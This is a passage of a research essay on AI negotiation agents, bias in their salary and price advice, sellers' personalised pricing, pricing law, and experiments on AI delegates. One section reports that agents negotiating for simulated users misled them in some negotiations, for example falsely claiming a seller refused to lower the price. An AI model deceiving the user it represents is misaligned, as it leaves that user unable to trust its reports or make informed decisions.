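One defence of advising women to ask for less is that it may protect their offers, because some employers react badly to women who push hard. Women seem to expect this reaction. *ACE* (2024), a paper on an AI negotiation coach, cites a study by Amanatullah and Morris that links women's less assertive bargaining to a fear of backlash. The experiments that Roussille cites also suggest that pushing women to negotiate can backfire.

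However, the models' advice doesn't look like a forecast of how employers behave. In the study by Born and colleagues, the gap was ten times as large for Claude as for Llama, and in the study by Kearney and colleagues, Llama3 suggested more for women. Employers' reactions don't depend on which model a woman has consulted, so these results can't all be realistic.

The penalty also seems to vary with the setting. On Hired.com, women asked for more with no sign of losing interviews. In *Using Intelligent Agents to Examine Gender in Negotiations*, by Johnson, DeVault and colleagues, 440 computer science students negotiated a job offer with an automated recruiter. Some first read material that might discourage women, such as reviews describing sexism at the company. The researchers found little evidence that this material affected the women's results, and argue that unequal treatment by recruiters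 deserves more attention as a cause of lower pay. If the other side doesn't know the user's gender, an agent that asks for less to avoid a penalty gives up money with no benefit to the user.

Where people are penalized for negotiating aggressively, cautious advice could make the penalty permanent. Geiger and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which women and minorities negotiate less aggressively because they often face discrimination when they push harder. If millions of agents ask for less on behalf of women, a woman who asks for the normal salary stands out even more. The low requests also enter the salary records that later agents use as benchmarks.

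Suppose women ask for 6% less than men, and employers penalise only women who ask for over 2% more than the average woman did the year before. Agents that always request the women's average would keep the gap at 6%. If they requested 2% more each year, they would almost close it in three years without triggering the penalty. Real employers don't follow such a neat rule, but the example shows that an agent can avoid a penalty without accepting the whole gap.

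The individual user still bears the risk, and someone with a single job offer may have more reason to be careful than someone with three. An agent could explain the risk and let the user choose instead of quietly lowering the figure.

Born and colleagues discuss a similar defence of the non-salary advice, that women may on average care more about flexible hours. They reply that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is right. They also cite research by Jalal, in which women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike when people were shown the long-term cost in pay. An agent can more easily find out what its user wants by asking.

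### Hiding identity, supplying numbers and testing

An agent can easily withhold the user's name when writing to a stranger, but it's harder to hide the user's identity from the agent itself. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models can still tell a person's group from a résumé with the identifying details removed. A developer could get around this by having one model talk to the user and pass only the relevant facts, such as the job and years of experience, to a second model that chooses the numbers. Some personal facts matter, though, because a user who is expecting a child may want the agent to bargain for parental leave.

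Numerical anchors have the best evidence, from the purchase questions in *What's in a Name?* and the salary box on Hired.com. They work only if everyone in the same position gets the same number, such as a market value. Even then, an anchor for the opening offer doesn't stop the agent from conceding sooner for some users, and it can't correct advice about which terms to negotiate.

A company could test its agent for remaining differences before release. It would create pairs of users with the same goods, limits and wishes but different names or stored profiles, have the agent negotiate for each of them against the same opponents, and compare both the opening offers and the final prices. If prices have a standard deviation of σ, the company would need about 16σ²/d² negotiations per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. With a standard deviation of $1,000, that is 1,600 per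 group to detect a gap of $100 and 6,400 to detect one of $50. Running that many negotiations would be impractical with human testers but is easy with software.

One test that finds no gap would not be enough to rule out bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group changed the size of the measured gap and even its direction. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit methods on ten leading models and found that the methods detected bias but ranked the models differently. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend testing realistic cues both alone and in combination, using conversations of several turns, and choosing measures of success in advance. A company would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the underlying model, since the same question produced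 a gap of $1,594 with one model and $15,915 with another.

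## Sellers' AI that knows who is buying

Testing a buyer's agent for bias doesn't protect the buyer from the seller's agent, which may also treat people differently. A car salesperson has a few minutes to judge customers by their clothes, accent and old car, while a seller's agent could start with a customer's address, browsing history and past purchases, and compare them with data from thousands of earlier deals.

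### From data to a price

To estimate what a buyer would pay, a seller needs records of earlier offers, including those that customers refused. A customer who refuses $22,000 had a reservation price below that, and one who accepts had a reservation price at least that high. With enough records, a program can estimate A(p | x), the probability that a customer with data x would pay a price p. It then looks for the price with the highest expected profit:

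expected profit = (p − cost) × A(p | x)

A higher price earns more on each sale but loses more customers. In a negotiation, the seller's agent could open above the price it estimates to be most profitable, hold out for that price, and revise the estimate as the customer replies.

Data can produce a gap between groups even if it doesn't mention race or gender. Suppose a car costs a dealer $20,000, and every customer is either Black or white. Customers who can easily get to another dealer would pay up to $21,000, and those who can't would pay up to $22,000. The dealer's program can't distinguish these two types of customer, but it has each customer's postcode and data on how past customers from there behaved.

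| | Riverside | Hillside |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 |
| Black customers | 60 | 10 |
| Customers who can't easily shop around | 70% | 20% |
| Expected profit per customer at $21,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected profit per customer at $22,000 | $1,400 | $400 |
| Price the program chooses | $22,000 | $21,000 |

Of the 70 Black customers, 60 live in Riverside, compared with 40 of the 130 white customers. The average quote is therefore $21,857 for Black customers and $21,308 for white customers, a gap of $549. The program has no information about race, and knowing it wouldn't improve its guesses if Black and white neighbours are equally able to shop around.

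If a seller's program sets prices by postcode alone, an auditor who compared Black and white customers from the same postcode would find no price gap. Removing the postcode from the data might not close the overall gap between the groups, because the program could get much the same information from where customers shop or which phone they use. Any trait that affects the price and is more common in one group than in the other can create a gap.

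What the customer says can override the postcode. Suppose 60% of customers who can shop around mention a rival's price, and 10% of the others do so as a bluff. When a Riverside customer mentions one, the probability that they can't shop around falls from 70% to

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%

At 28%, the dealer earns more by asking for $21,000. If neither customer says anything, the dealer still quotes $22,000 to the one from Riverside but $21,000 to the one from Hillside. A buyer agent could close this gap by always presenting a rival quote, at least until so many agents do this that sellers no longer learn anything from it.

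### What automation removed from mortgage lending

Mortgages offer some of the best evidence on what happens when software replaces the people who set prices. In the United States, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), guarantee many home loans. They charge for default risk using a schedule based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of that schedule pose the same default risk to the lender, so risk should not explain a difference in their interest rates.

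In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used this to compare borrowers of equal risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. The gap was especially large in neighbourhoods where many minority residents live, much as in the Riverside example. In the working paper of the same title, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) had estimated the gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan.

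NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* notes that some people had expected algorithms to narrow such gaps by replacing loan officers. In the 2019 version of their study, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that the price gap was about 40% smaller at FinTech lenders, which process applications online. But in the published version, they found similar gaps at FinTech and other lenders for GSE loans. FinTech lenders had smaller gaps only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves many borrowers with small deposits.

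Automation seems to have reduced discrimination more in loan approvals than in pricing. Bartlett and colleagues estimated in 2019 that lenders had rejected between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015, but found no such discrimination by FinTech lenders. Both results make sense if the software is designed to increase profit. A lender earns nothing by turning away a good borrower, but it can earn more by charging extra to borrowers who are unlikely to compare rates.

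The price gap is disputed. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found that Black and Hispanic borrowers with FHA loans paid higher interest rates but lower upfront charges, which offset the difference. Borrowers also choose their lenders, so those who apply online may differ from those who visit a branch. Online lenders mostly quote rates without haggling, so it is unclear what a lender's negotiating agent would do.

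### A copilot that raised house prices

In January 2019, China's largest platform for resale homes gave its estate agents an AI copilot in the app where they chatted with clients. For buyers, it recommended homes based on the conversation and the buyer's browsing history, and suggested replies the estate agent could send. For sellers, it suggested price changes and wrote listings. The estate agents often represented both sides of a sale. They could ignore the copilot's suggestions, but by the end of the year they were following about 60% of them.

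*AI Copilots in Real Estate* (Cong, Hui and Zhou, 2025) analyses an experiment that the company ran in Jinan, a city of about nine million people. For 11 months, the company blocked the copilot in 34 randomly chosen neighbourhoods and left it on in 34 others. Where the copilot was off, 52.7% of listings sold within three months, and the share was 11 percentage points higher where it was on. With the copilot on, sellers waited about 31% less time for a sale and buyers spent about 36% less time searching. Prices were 4.8% higher, yet both buyers and sellers gave their estate agents better ratings.

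Sellers clearly gained, since they sold faster and for more. Whether buyers gained is harder to tell. In the 18 other cities that Cong and colleagues studied, the average home cost about 2.4 million yuan, so a 4.8% increase would be roughly 117,000 yuan (about $17,000). A typical buyer there searched for 13 days, so a 36% reduction would save about five. Few buyers would pay $17,000 to save five days, so most would have benefited only if they found a home they liked considerably better.

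Some evidence suggests that they did. In those cities, the rise in prices depended on how many buyers used the app, not how many sellers did. After the copilot arrived, prices rose about 1.2% more in districts where the share of buyers using the app was 10 percentage points higher. If the copilot had only helped sellers bargain harder, we would expect the opposite pattern. Buyers also viewed fewer homes. Cong and colleagues conclude that the copilot mainly made searching and matching easier and did not just transfer money from buyers to sellers.

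But buyers are also willing to pay more for a better match, and an estate agent who represents both sides can see how keen they are. The study can't distinguish buyers who gladly pay more for a better home from those who pay more because the seller's side knows how much they want it. The better ratings don't show which happened, because buyers rated the service without knowing what they would have paid without the copilot. Similarly, people with the weaker model in Project Deal rated their deals as fair.

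The copilot helped inexperienced and low-performing estate agents most, just as AI helped beginners most in customer support. This narrowed the differences between agents. The study does not compare richer and poorer buyers, so we don't know whether it also narrowed the differences between clients.

### Holding a seller to its chatbot's word

In 2026, some car dealerships let chatbots quote prices and arrange deals. Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto and texted with "Quinn", who he thought was an employee. According to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*, Quinn offered him $27,162.79 and booked an appointment for that afternoon. An employee then called to say that Quinn was an AI, that the offer was a mistake and that the car was worth about $20,000. Hughes (2026) reported the case in June in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer,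 Dealer Revokes It*.

The dealership said the chatbot had confused what Giacomelli still owed on his loan with what the car was worth. The chatbot had in effect set a personalised price by accident, in his favour. If he had owed only $12,000, the same error could have cost him about $8,000, and he might never have noticed.

BMW Toronto honoured the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. It also said that only human employees would present buyback offers in future and that customers would know when they were dealing with AI. Most customers can't count on help from a journalist, so it matters what the law would do for them.

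A company can't usually escape a deal just because software made it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. But courts may cancel a contract if one side made a serious mistake and the other knew or should have known about it. The customer who got a Californian Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell an SUV for $1 in 2023 would probably lose for that reason. Giacomelli would have had a better case because his offer was generous but believable.

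In a related case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger won about C$800, including fees and interest, and few people would bring a case for that amount.

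If a company can cancel its agent's mistakes and its customers can't, even random errors will cost customers money. Suppose a dealer's chatbot offers $2,000 too much for half the cars it buys and $2,000 too little for the other half. If the dealer corrects only the high offers, customers lose an average of $1,000 per car. Customers who look up their car's value would catch the low offers, so the loss would fall on those who don't. A customer's own agent could help by checking each offer against recent sales and recording what the chatbot promised.

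### Random prices and personal prices

In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative published a study of Instacart, a grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers had looked up the same products at the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that it varied prices at random to see how shoppers responded, and that it did not use personal data to do so. Later that month it ended the tests.

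Random price tests and personalised pricing can look identical to a shopper, but they affect equality differently. Suppose half of all shoppers see peanut butter for $5.00 and half see it for $5.50. If Instacart assigns the prices by lottery, there is no expected gap between Black and white shoppers. If it assigns them by postcode, and 60% of Black shoppers and 40% of white shoppers see the higher price, the price Black shoppers see is 10 cents higher on average, though the spread is still 50 cents. Shoppers in the postcodes assigned the higher price would also pay more every week.

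Random price tests can still lead to personal prices. If a seller keeps each shopper's data together with the price they saw and whether they bought, it can use those records to estimate A(p | x).

On January 8, 2026, New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart about the price differences. According to the law firm Proskauer, the letter argued that a company must tell customers when an algorithm uses their behaviour and other personal data to set prices. A purely random price test would not use personal data this way, but outsiders would need data on many shoppers, or access to the company's software, to confirm that a test was random.

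The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, tried to get that access in 2024, when it asked eight consultancies and software firms about the pricing tools they sell. As Faegre Drinker's *Different Shoppers, Different Prices* (2026) recounts, staff reported in January 2025 that these firms had at least 250 clients, and that the tools could draw on customers' location, browsing history and abandoned shopping carts. But the agency's new leadership closed the study, saying it had revealed nothing about actual pricing decisions.

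In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Delta, Walmart and Instacart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. They had 45 days to reply, so answers were due in mid-December (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Delta, JetBlue and Walmart denied using personal data to set individual prices (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others*). Target said it did not use such data to raise individual prices.

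The public evidence is thin so far. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes a San Francisco reporter who found cheaper rates for the same New York hotel rooms when he changed his browser's apparent location to Phoenix or the Midwest. She also mentions a whistleblower's allegation that a ride-hailing app charged more to people with low phone batteries. None of the nine companies in the FTC's study haggles with its customers, so the study is unlikely to show what car dealers do.

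### Which laws reach a haggled price

Lawmakers wrote most of the new rules on personalised pricing for shops that post prices. Older discrimination laws apply to haggling too, but they are a poor fit for software that never uses race or gender directly. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Law or proposal | What it restricts | Does it cover a haggled price? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Rights Act of 1866 (US) | Racial discrimination in contracts | Yes, if race was the reason |
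| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Discrimination in credit by race, sex and other traits | Yes for an interest rate, no for the price of a car |
| Fair Housing Act (US) | Discrimination in homes and home loans by race, sex and other traits | Yes |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Undisclosed use of personal data to set prices | Yes, though car dealers may be exempt |
| New York State's bill to ban the practice | Algorithms that use personal data to charge people differently | Probably |
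| Maryland and New Jersey laws | Personalised grocery prices | No, unless groceries are haggled over |
| Connecticut law | Personalised prices at retailers and delivery services | Uncertain |
| New York City and Seattle bans | Different prices based on personal data | Uncertain |
| FTC's proposed policy | Undisclosed personalised prices where people expect a single price | Probably not where haggling is normal |
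| EU Consumer Rights Directive | Undisclosed automated personalised prices | Yes online, no in a showroom |
| EU equality directives | Race and sex discrimination in goods and services | Yes |

The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, so it would apply to a dealer who quotes Black customers higher prices because they are Black. But the customer has to prove that the dealer discriminated deliberately and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, that the price would have been lower if the customer weren't Black. This would be very hard to prove against the program in the Riverside example. The Act also doesn't cover sex, and no general federal law forbids a dealer to charge women more for a car, although some state laws do.

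US regulators have applied credit discrimination law to negotiated terms. In 2013 the lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million after federal agencies found that minority borrowers had paid larger interest markups on car loans arranged by dealers. The agencies relied on differences in outcomes and did not need to show intent to discriminate. In November 2025, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

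New York's disclosure law took effect on November 10, 2025, after surviving a free-speech challenge, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). A company that uses a consumer's personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* notes that the state's attorney general cited higher prices based on postcode as an example of what companies must disclose.

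The text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* applies to any "offer" and makes no exception for negotiation. But it exempts financial institutions to the extent that a federal privacy law covers them, and the federal law treats car dealers who arrange loans as financial institutions. It isn't clear whether the exemption extends to the price of the car. The New York law protects only people who buy, lease or receive something, so a New Yorker who sold a car to a dealer, as Giacomelli did in Toronto, would get no disclosure.

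The disclosure doesn't reveal whether a shopper's price is higher or lower than other people's. Many human shoppers may ignore it, but a buyer agent could treat it as a reason to get another quote.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and voted to ban surveillance pricing (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). As of mid-November, the governor had not signed the ban. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2025) would remove the exemption for financial institutions, though sellers could still consider a customer's creditworthiness. Fines would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

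The bill defines a "reference price" as one openly offered to the public, so a haggled price doesn't count as one. But it separately bans any offer that uses "surveillance pricing", meaning an algorithm that uses personal data to offer people different prices. Personal data includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer. Read literally, this could include the consumer's own counteroffer, in which case a seller's agent could hardly haggle. Because the ban covers only algorithms, a human salesperson could still judge the same customer by her clothes.

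Most other new laws are narrower. New Jersey's applies only to groceries, but it covers data from cameras and sensors in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). Seattle enacted a ban in October 2026, and New York City's council voted 44 to 5 the next month for one with fines of up to $1,000. The exceptions New York's council announced cover discounts and rewards, but not haggling. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, and California's was still pending in August.

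In August 2026 the FTC proposed that companies disclose personalised prices, and the kinds of data behind them, where people reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) acknowledges that personalised prices are a "long-established norm in some markets". Car dealers could argue that theirs is one of those markets, since customers expect to haggle. But customers may not expect the dealer to know that they have no other way to get to work.

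Since 2022, European Union law has required traders selling online or by phone to tell consumers, before they commit, if automated decision-making has personalised the price. The rule makes no exception for negotiation, but traders don't have to explain which data they used or how the price changed.

EU equality law could do more about proxies, because it also prohibits neutral-looking practices that put one ethnic group or sex at a particular disadvantage without good justification. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters out of reach throughout a mostly Roma district. It ruled that this could be discriminatory even though it affected every resident. A Riverside customer could make a similar argument about a price based on postcode.

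### When personalised prices help poorer buyers

Personalised pricing can benefit people with less money if a single price would have kept them out of the market. Suppose a product costs $20 to supply, and fifty better-off customers would pay $100 while fifty poorer ones would pay $45. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it does best at $100, making a profit of $4,000 and selling nothing to the poorer customers. If it can tell the groups apart, it can also sell to the poorer customers for just under $45 without making anyone worse off.

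But if there are 20 better-off customers and 80 poorer ones, the seller's best single price is $45 and everyone buys. Personalised pricing lets the seller charge the better-off customers up to $55 more, while the poorer ones gain almost nothing. Whether personalised pricing helps poorer people or just earns the seller more therefore depends on what the single price would have been.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, who also worked on the Camry experiment, tested this with real customers in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They randomised the prices that the recruitment site ZipRecruiter offered to employers, then used the results to design personalised prices. Compared with the most profitable single price, personalised prices raised expected profits by 19% and reduced customers' total gains, even though more than 60% of customers would have paid less.

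The argument also assumes that poorer people have lower reservation prices. This is more plausible for a software subscription than for a car, where a buyer with no transport may have to accept whatever the nearest dealer asks. In the Autobytel study, Black buyers without a trade-in paid a larger premium than those with one. A program trained on such sales would learn to charge more to people who can't shop around, many of whom have little money. Several of the FTC's examples of worrying practices involve charging such people more, such as a food delivery company that raises prices for people who probably can't leave home.

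Competition makes a good result more likely. If several dealers can identify a customer who would pay $22,000, each has a reason to undercut the others, and the price falls towards their cost. This works only if the customer gets several quotes, which people in Riverside struggle to do and a buyer agent could do for them.

In haggled markets, personalised pricing by software would usually replace a salesperson's guess about what each customer would pay, rather than a single price for everyone. Better data could therefore help a Black customer who has a firm quote from another dealer, if salespeople now overestimate what that customer would pay, but it would hurt customers who would pay more than salespeople assume.

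A seller could keep much of the benefit by using personal data only to lower a public price. The New York bill would allow discounts for broad groups, such as veterans, teachers or older people, if customers identify themselves voluntarily and everyone who qualifies gets the same terms. It might also allow a discount for people on low incomes. A buyer agent could find the discount and prove that its user qualifies without revealing the user's address or how badly they need the car.

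## Experiments on advisers, delegates and how people treat a party represented by AI

A buyer agent can keep its user's address from a seller only if the user lets it negotiate for them. Many people may prefer to negotiate for themselves, and a seller who notices that an AI is bargaining may treat its user worse. Several experiments from 2026 are relevant to both problems. Most of them used games with chips or points, which let researchers measure exactly what each side gained but leave out much of what happens in a real sale.

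### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* put 243 people into groups of three to play a trading game from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player's values for the other colours are private and random, between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns to offer chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accept or decline. If both accept, one of them gets the trade at random. Players' pay depends on how much their chips have gained in value after nine turns.

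Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. If the first sells the second five blue chips for five green ones, the first gains $1.50 and the second gains $2.00. Such trades are hard to find without knowing the other players' values.

Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, and decided turn by turn whether to use it. Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three kinds. Nobody could see whether the others were using AI.

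| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Suggests a move, which the player can change | Comments on the player's planned move | Makes the move, with no veto |
| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72% | 62% | 65% |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Change in the group's total gains, compared with no AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |

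The remaining 21% would rather have played without AI. People who chose the adviser often said that they liked staying in control.

The last row measures gains as a share of the most a group could have earned without leaving anyone worse off. Groups without AI reached 54%. The delegate's 8.4-point increase has a p-value of 0.033, but it is not statistically significant after correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.100). The groups without AI also came from the earlier study by Qian and colleagues, so the two sets of players may have differed in other ways.

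The researchers think the delegate did best because people follow good advice only partly. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Players changed only 31% of their offers after the coach's comments.

The completed trades don't fully support this explanation. Accepted offers made with AI help were about as numerous and as valuable in adviser games (158, creating $3.20 each on average) as in delegate games (160, creating $3.29). By a rough calculation, nearly nine-tenths of the delegate's advantage over the adviser came from offers people made without AI, which created $3.11 each in delegate games and $2.68 in adviser games. The delegates' offers may have encouraged other players to propose better trades, but if so, offers made with the adviser's help should have done the same.

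Delegates do not seem to have exploited players who did not use them. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier study, and slightly more than the delegate's users in the same games. The 21.6% increase is not statistically significant either, and people who chose to play alone may have been better traders. The researchers also warn that the increase might disappear if players knew that some offers came from an AI and became more guarded.

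People who wanted AI help in future had found the game harder than those who didn't, and players who found it harder earned less. If the same kinds of people use agents in real markets, the help will go to those who need it, as it seems to have done with Autobytel. But people who trusted AI less also used it less, so distrust could keep some people from getting that help.

### A user who stays involved

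*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* found that agents did better when they could consult a user than when they had only written instructions, the opposite of what we would expect if people dilute good advice. The study covered 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. Another language model played the user, who gave guidance at the start, answered questions and had to approve the deal. In the main comparison, the agent on the other side had no user to consult.

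Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in the opening conversation, and there was no gain when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Agents with an active user generally conceded in smaller steps and held out for longer, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. They also presented the user's flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents without a user.

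The type of game may explain the conflict with the trading experiment. The gain was largest, at 36%, when a buyer and seller haggled over the price of a single item, where one side's gain was the other's loss. There was no clear gain in two games where players divided several items they valued differently, which is closer to trading chips. Firmness wins a larger share of a fixed surplus but does not help find trades that benefit both sides. The simulated users also let the agent make the offers, whereas the people with an adviser often rewrote the offers it suggested.

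If real users have the same effect, people with the time to answer their agent's questions will get better prices than people who tell it to proceed without answers.

Involved users also risked being misled by their own agents. This happened in 14.3% of negotiations, for example when an agent falsely said that a seller had refused to lower the price. Misleading users did not get them better deals. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, misled its user in half of its negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in under 2%.

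*Choose Your Agent* proposes that a delegate act by itself unless its user vetoes the move within a set time. But a user who relies on the agent's summary may approve a bad deal. In further tests with four models, removing the approval step cut the rate of misleading behaviour towards users from 13.4% to 4.3%, so requiring approval may encourage this behaviour. Letting the user read the full negotiation did not reduce the rate, although a real user could then check what the agent said.

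### Similar gains from different habits

Developers often judge a negotiating agent by its average gains, which can hide how it gets them. Qian and colleagues had 216 people play the trading game, then repeated the same games with groups of language models and groups of purpose-built "Bayesian" agents. A Bayesian agent keeps a probability for each value that the other players might place on their chips. It then makes the offer with the highest

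expected gain = gain if the trade happens × probability that someone accepts

The agent assumes that players accept any trade that benefits them. If someone turns down two green chips (worth $1.00 in total) for three blue ones, it infers that a blue chip is worth at least $0.33 to that player.

These are the results with three colours of chip:

| | Share of possible gains | Proposer's average gain from an accepted offer | Average number of chips given per chip received |
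|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o achieved almost the same total, but people mostly swapped similar numbers of chips, while GPT-4o gave away far more than it received. This generosity did little harm among copies of GPT-4o, because each also received generous offers. Against a Bayesian agent, GPT-4o would probably have kept making concessions and received few in return. We can't be sure, because Qian and colleagues never put different types of negotiator in the same game.

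The same problem affects price bargaining. If an agent haggles with a copy of itself and they always reach a deal, it averages half the surplus across the buyer and seller roles, however weak it is. A company that tests its agent only this way could therefore release one that loses badly to a tougher opponent.

The Bayesian agents' success may not carry over to people, who sometimes refuse profitable trades. In one game that Qian and colleagues describe, a player who valued blue chips at $0.30 turned down the offer in the example above, and a Bayesian agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion from that refusal.

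GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may concede less. Better instructions can also change how an agent negotiates. Qian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly proposed one-for-one swaps and earned less than people did. Groups of agents using the same model, with the more elaborate instructions written for *Choose Your Agent*, achieved 59.5% of the possible gains, compared with 53.7% for people.

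### The price of an AI label

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested how people react when they know they are facing an AI, which none of the results above show. Their experiment had 2,234 participants in the United States. In each of ten rounds, three players had two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value every second. Any two players could close a deal by keeping to the same division for ten seconds, and a player outside the deal got nothing.

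All the players were people, but the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. Players could not see their own labels, so someone labelled AI had no reason to bargain differently. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 per round and those labelled human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%.

Players labelled AI joined fewer deals than players labelled human (83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2%) and earned less when they did join (£0.87, compared with £1.00). The worse terms account for 71% of the overall earnings gap and exclusion for the other 29%. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals already gave the "AI" less, an average of 2.4 points compared with 3.3 for the "human". The overall gap narrowed little over ten rounds with the same partners.

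Half of the groups read that AI players acted independently, and the other half read that AI players might be acting for people who had delegated their decisions. The penalty was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data can't quite rule out that mentioning the person behind the AI modestly reduced the penalty, but most of it remained.

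Godazgar and colleagues took the game from research by Baranski and colleagues on gender. In that research, women earned less than men, mostly because other players left them out of deals. A platform that checked only how often people reach a deal would therefore detect much of the disadvantage women faced, but less than a third of the disadvantage that came with the AI label.

The gap was £0.22 in groups where two of the three players appeared to be human, and £0.12 in groups where two appeared to be AI. This suggests the penalty may shrink as agents become common. But the pattern was weaker when the researchers compared players who faced the same combination of opponents.

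### Offers to an AI that earns for someone else

People might offer an AI less because they expect it to accept less, or because they don't care what a machine earns. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) compared these explanations indirectly in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* by changing who benefited from the AI's earnings. At the University of Osaka, 78 students bargained over 100 points. A third of the students bargained with each other and the rest with GPT-5.4.

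The first player makes an offer, the second can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first can reject that and make a final offer. Each rejection multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. If both cared only about money, the first player would open by offering 16 points. The first player could take all 100 points at the last stage, which is worth 60 points one stage earlier, so the second player could keep at most 40 in the counteroffer. Those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player at the start.

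| | Facing a person | Facing an AI | Facing an AI whose earnings may go to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer people made | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered far more than 16 in every case, but they offered less to the AI. Their average offer to the AI did not rise when a human would receive the money, which agrees with what Godazgar and colleagues found about delegates. If people had offered the AI less only because a machine has no use for money, they should have offered more when a human benefited. The result fits better with people expecting an AI to settle for less. If that is the reason, an agent could reduce the penalty by showing a rival quote.

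Having a human beneficiary did make people more willing to accept a low offer from the AI. An agent known to act for a person might therefore do better by making the first offer than by waiting for one. The evidence is limited, because each version of the experiment had only 26 participants, who made repeated decisions. Fu and colleagues also told participants only that an AI's earnings might determine the participants' own pay, not someone else's, so some may have accepted low offers because they expected to benefit themselves.

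### Learning that the other side used AI

Knowing that a counterpart used AI can also affect how well a negotiator does. Bahmani (2026), in *Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation*, told some negotiators that their counterpart had used AI to train or to help with the negotiation. Women tended to get worse results when told this, while men's results stayed about the same.

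Two experiments only partly supported a difference between women's and men's reactions. Bahmani expected women to worry about confirming a stereotype and men to feel that their masculinity was under threat, but the evidence supported neither explanation.

Class may also affect how people bargain with AI. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Shen and Jin in which people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm than with a person, because they thought the algorithm was better informed. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. If these people also challenge a price less when an algorithm sets it, a dealer could gain by advertising that its quotes come from an AI. A buyer could respond by using an agent, which would not defer to the algorithm in this way unless its instructions or training led it to.

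### Hiding one trait and revealing another

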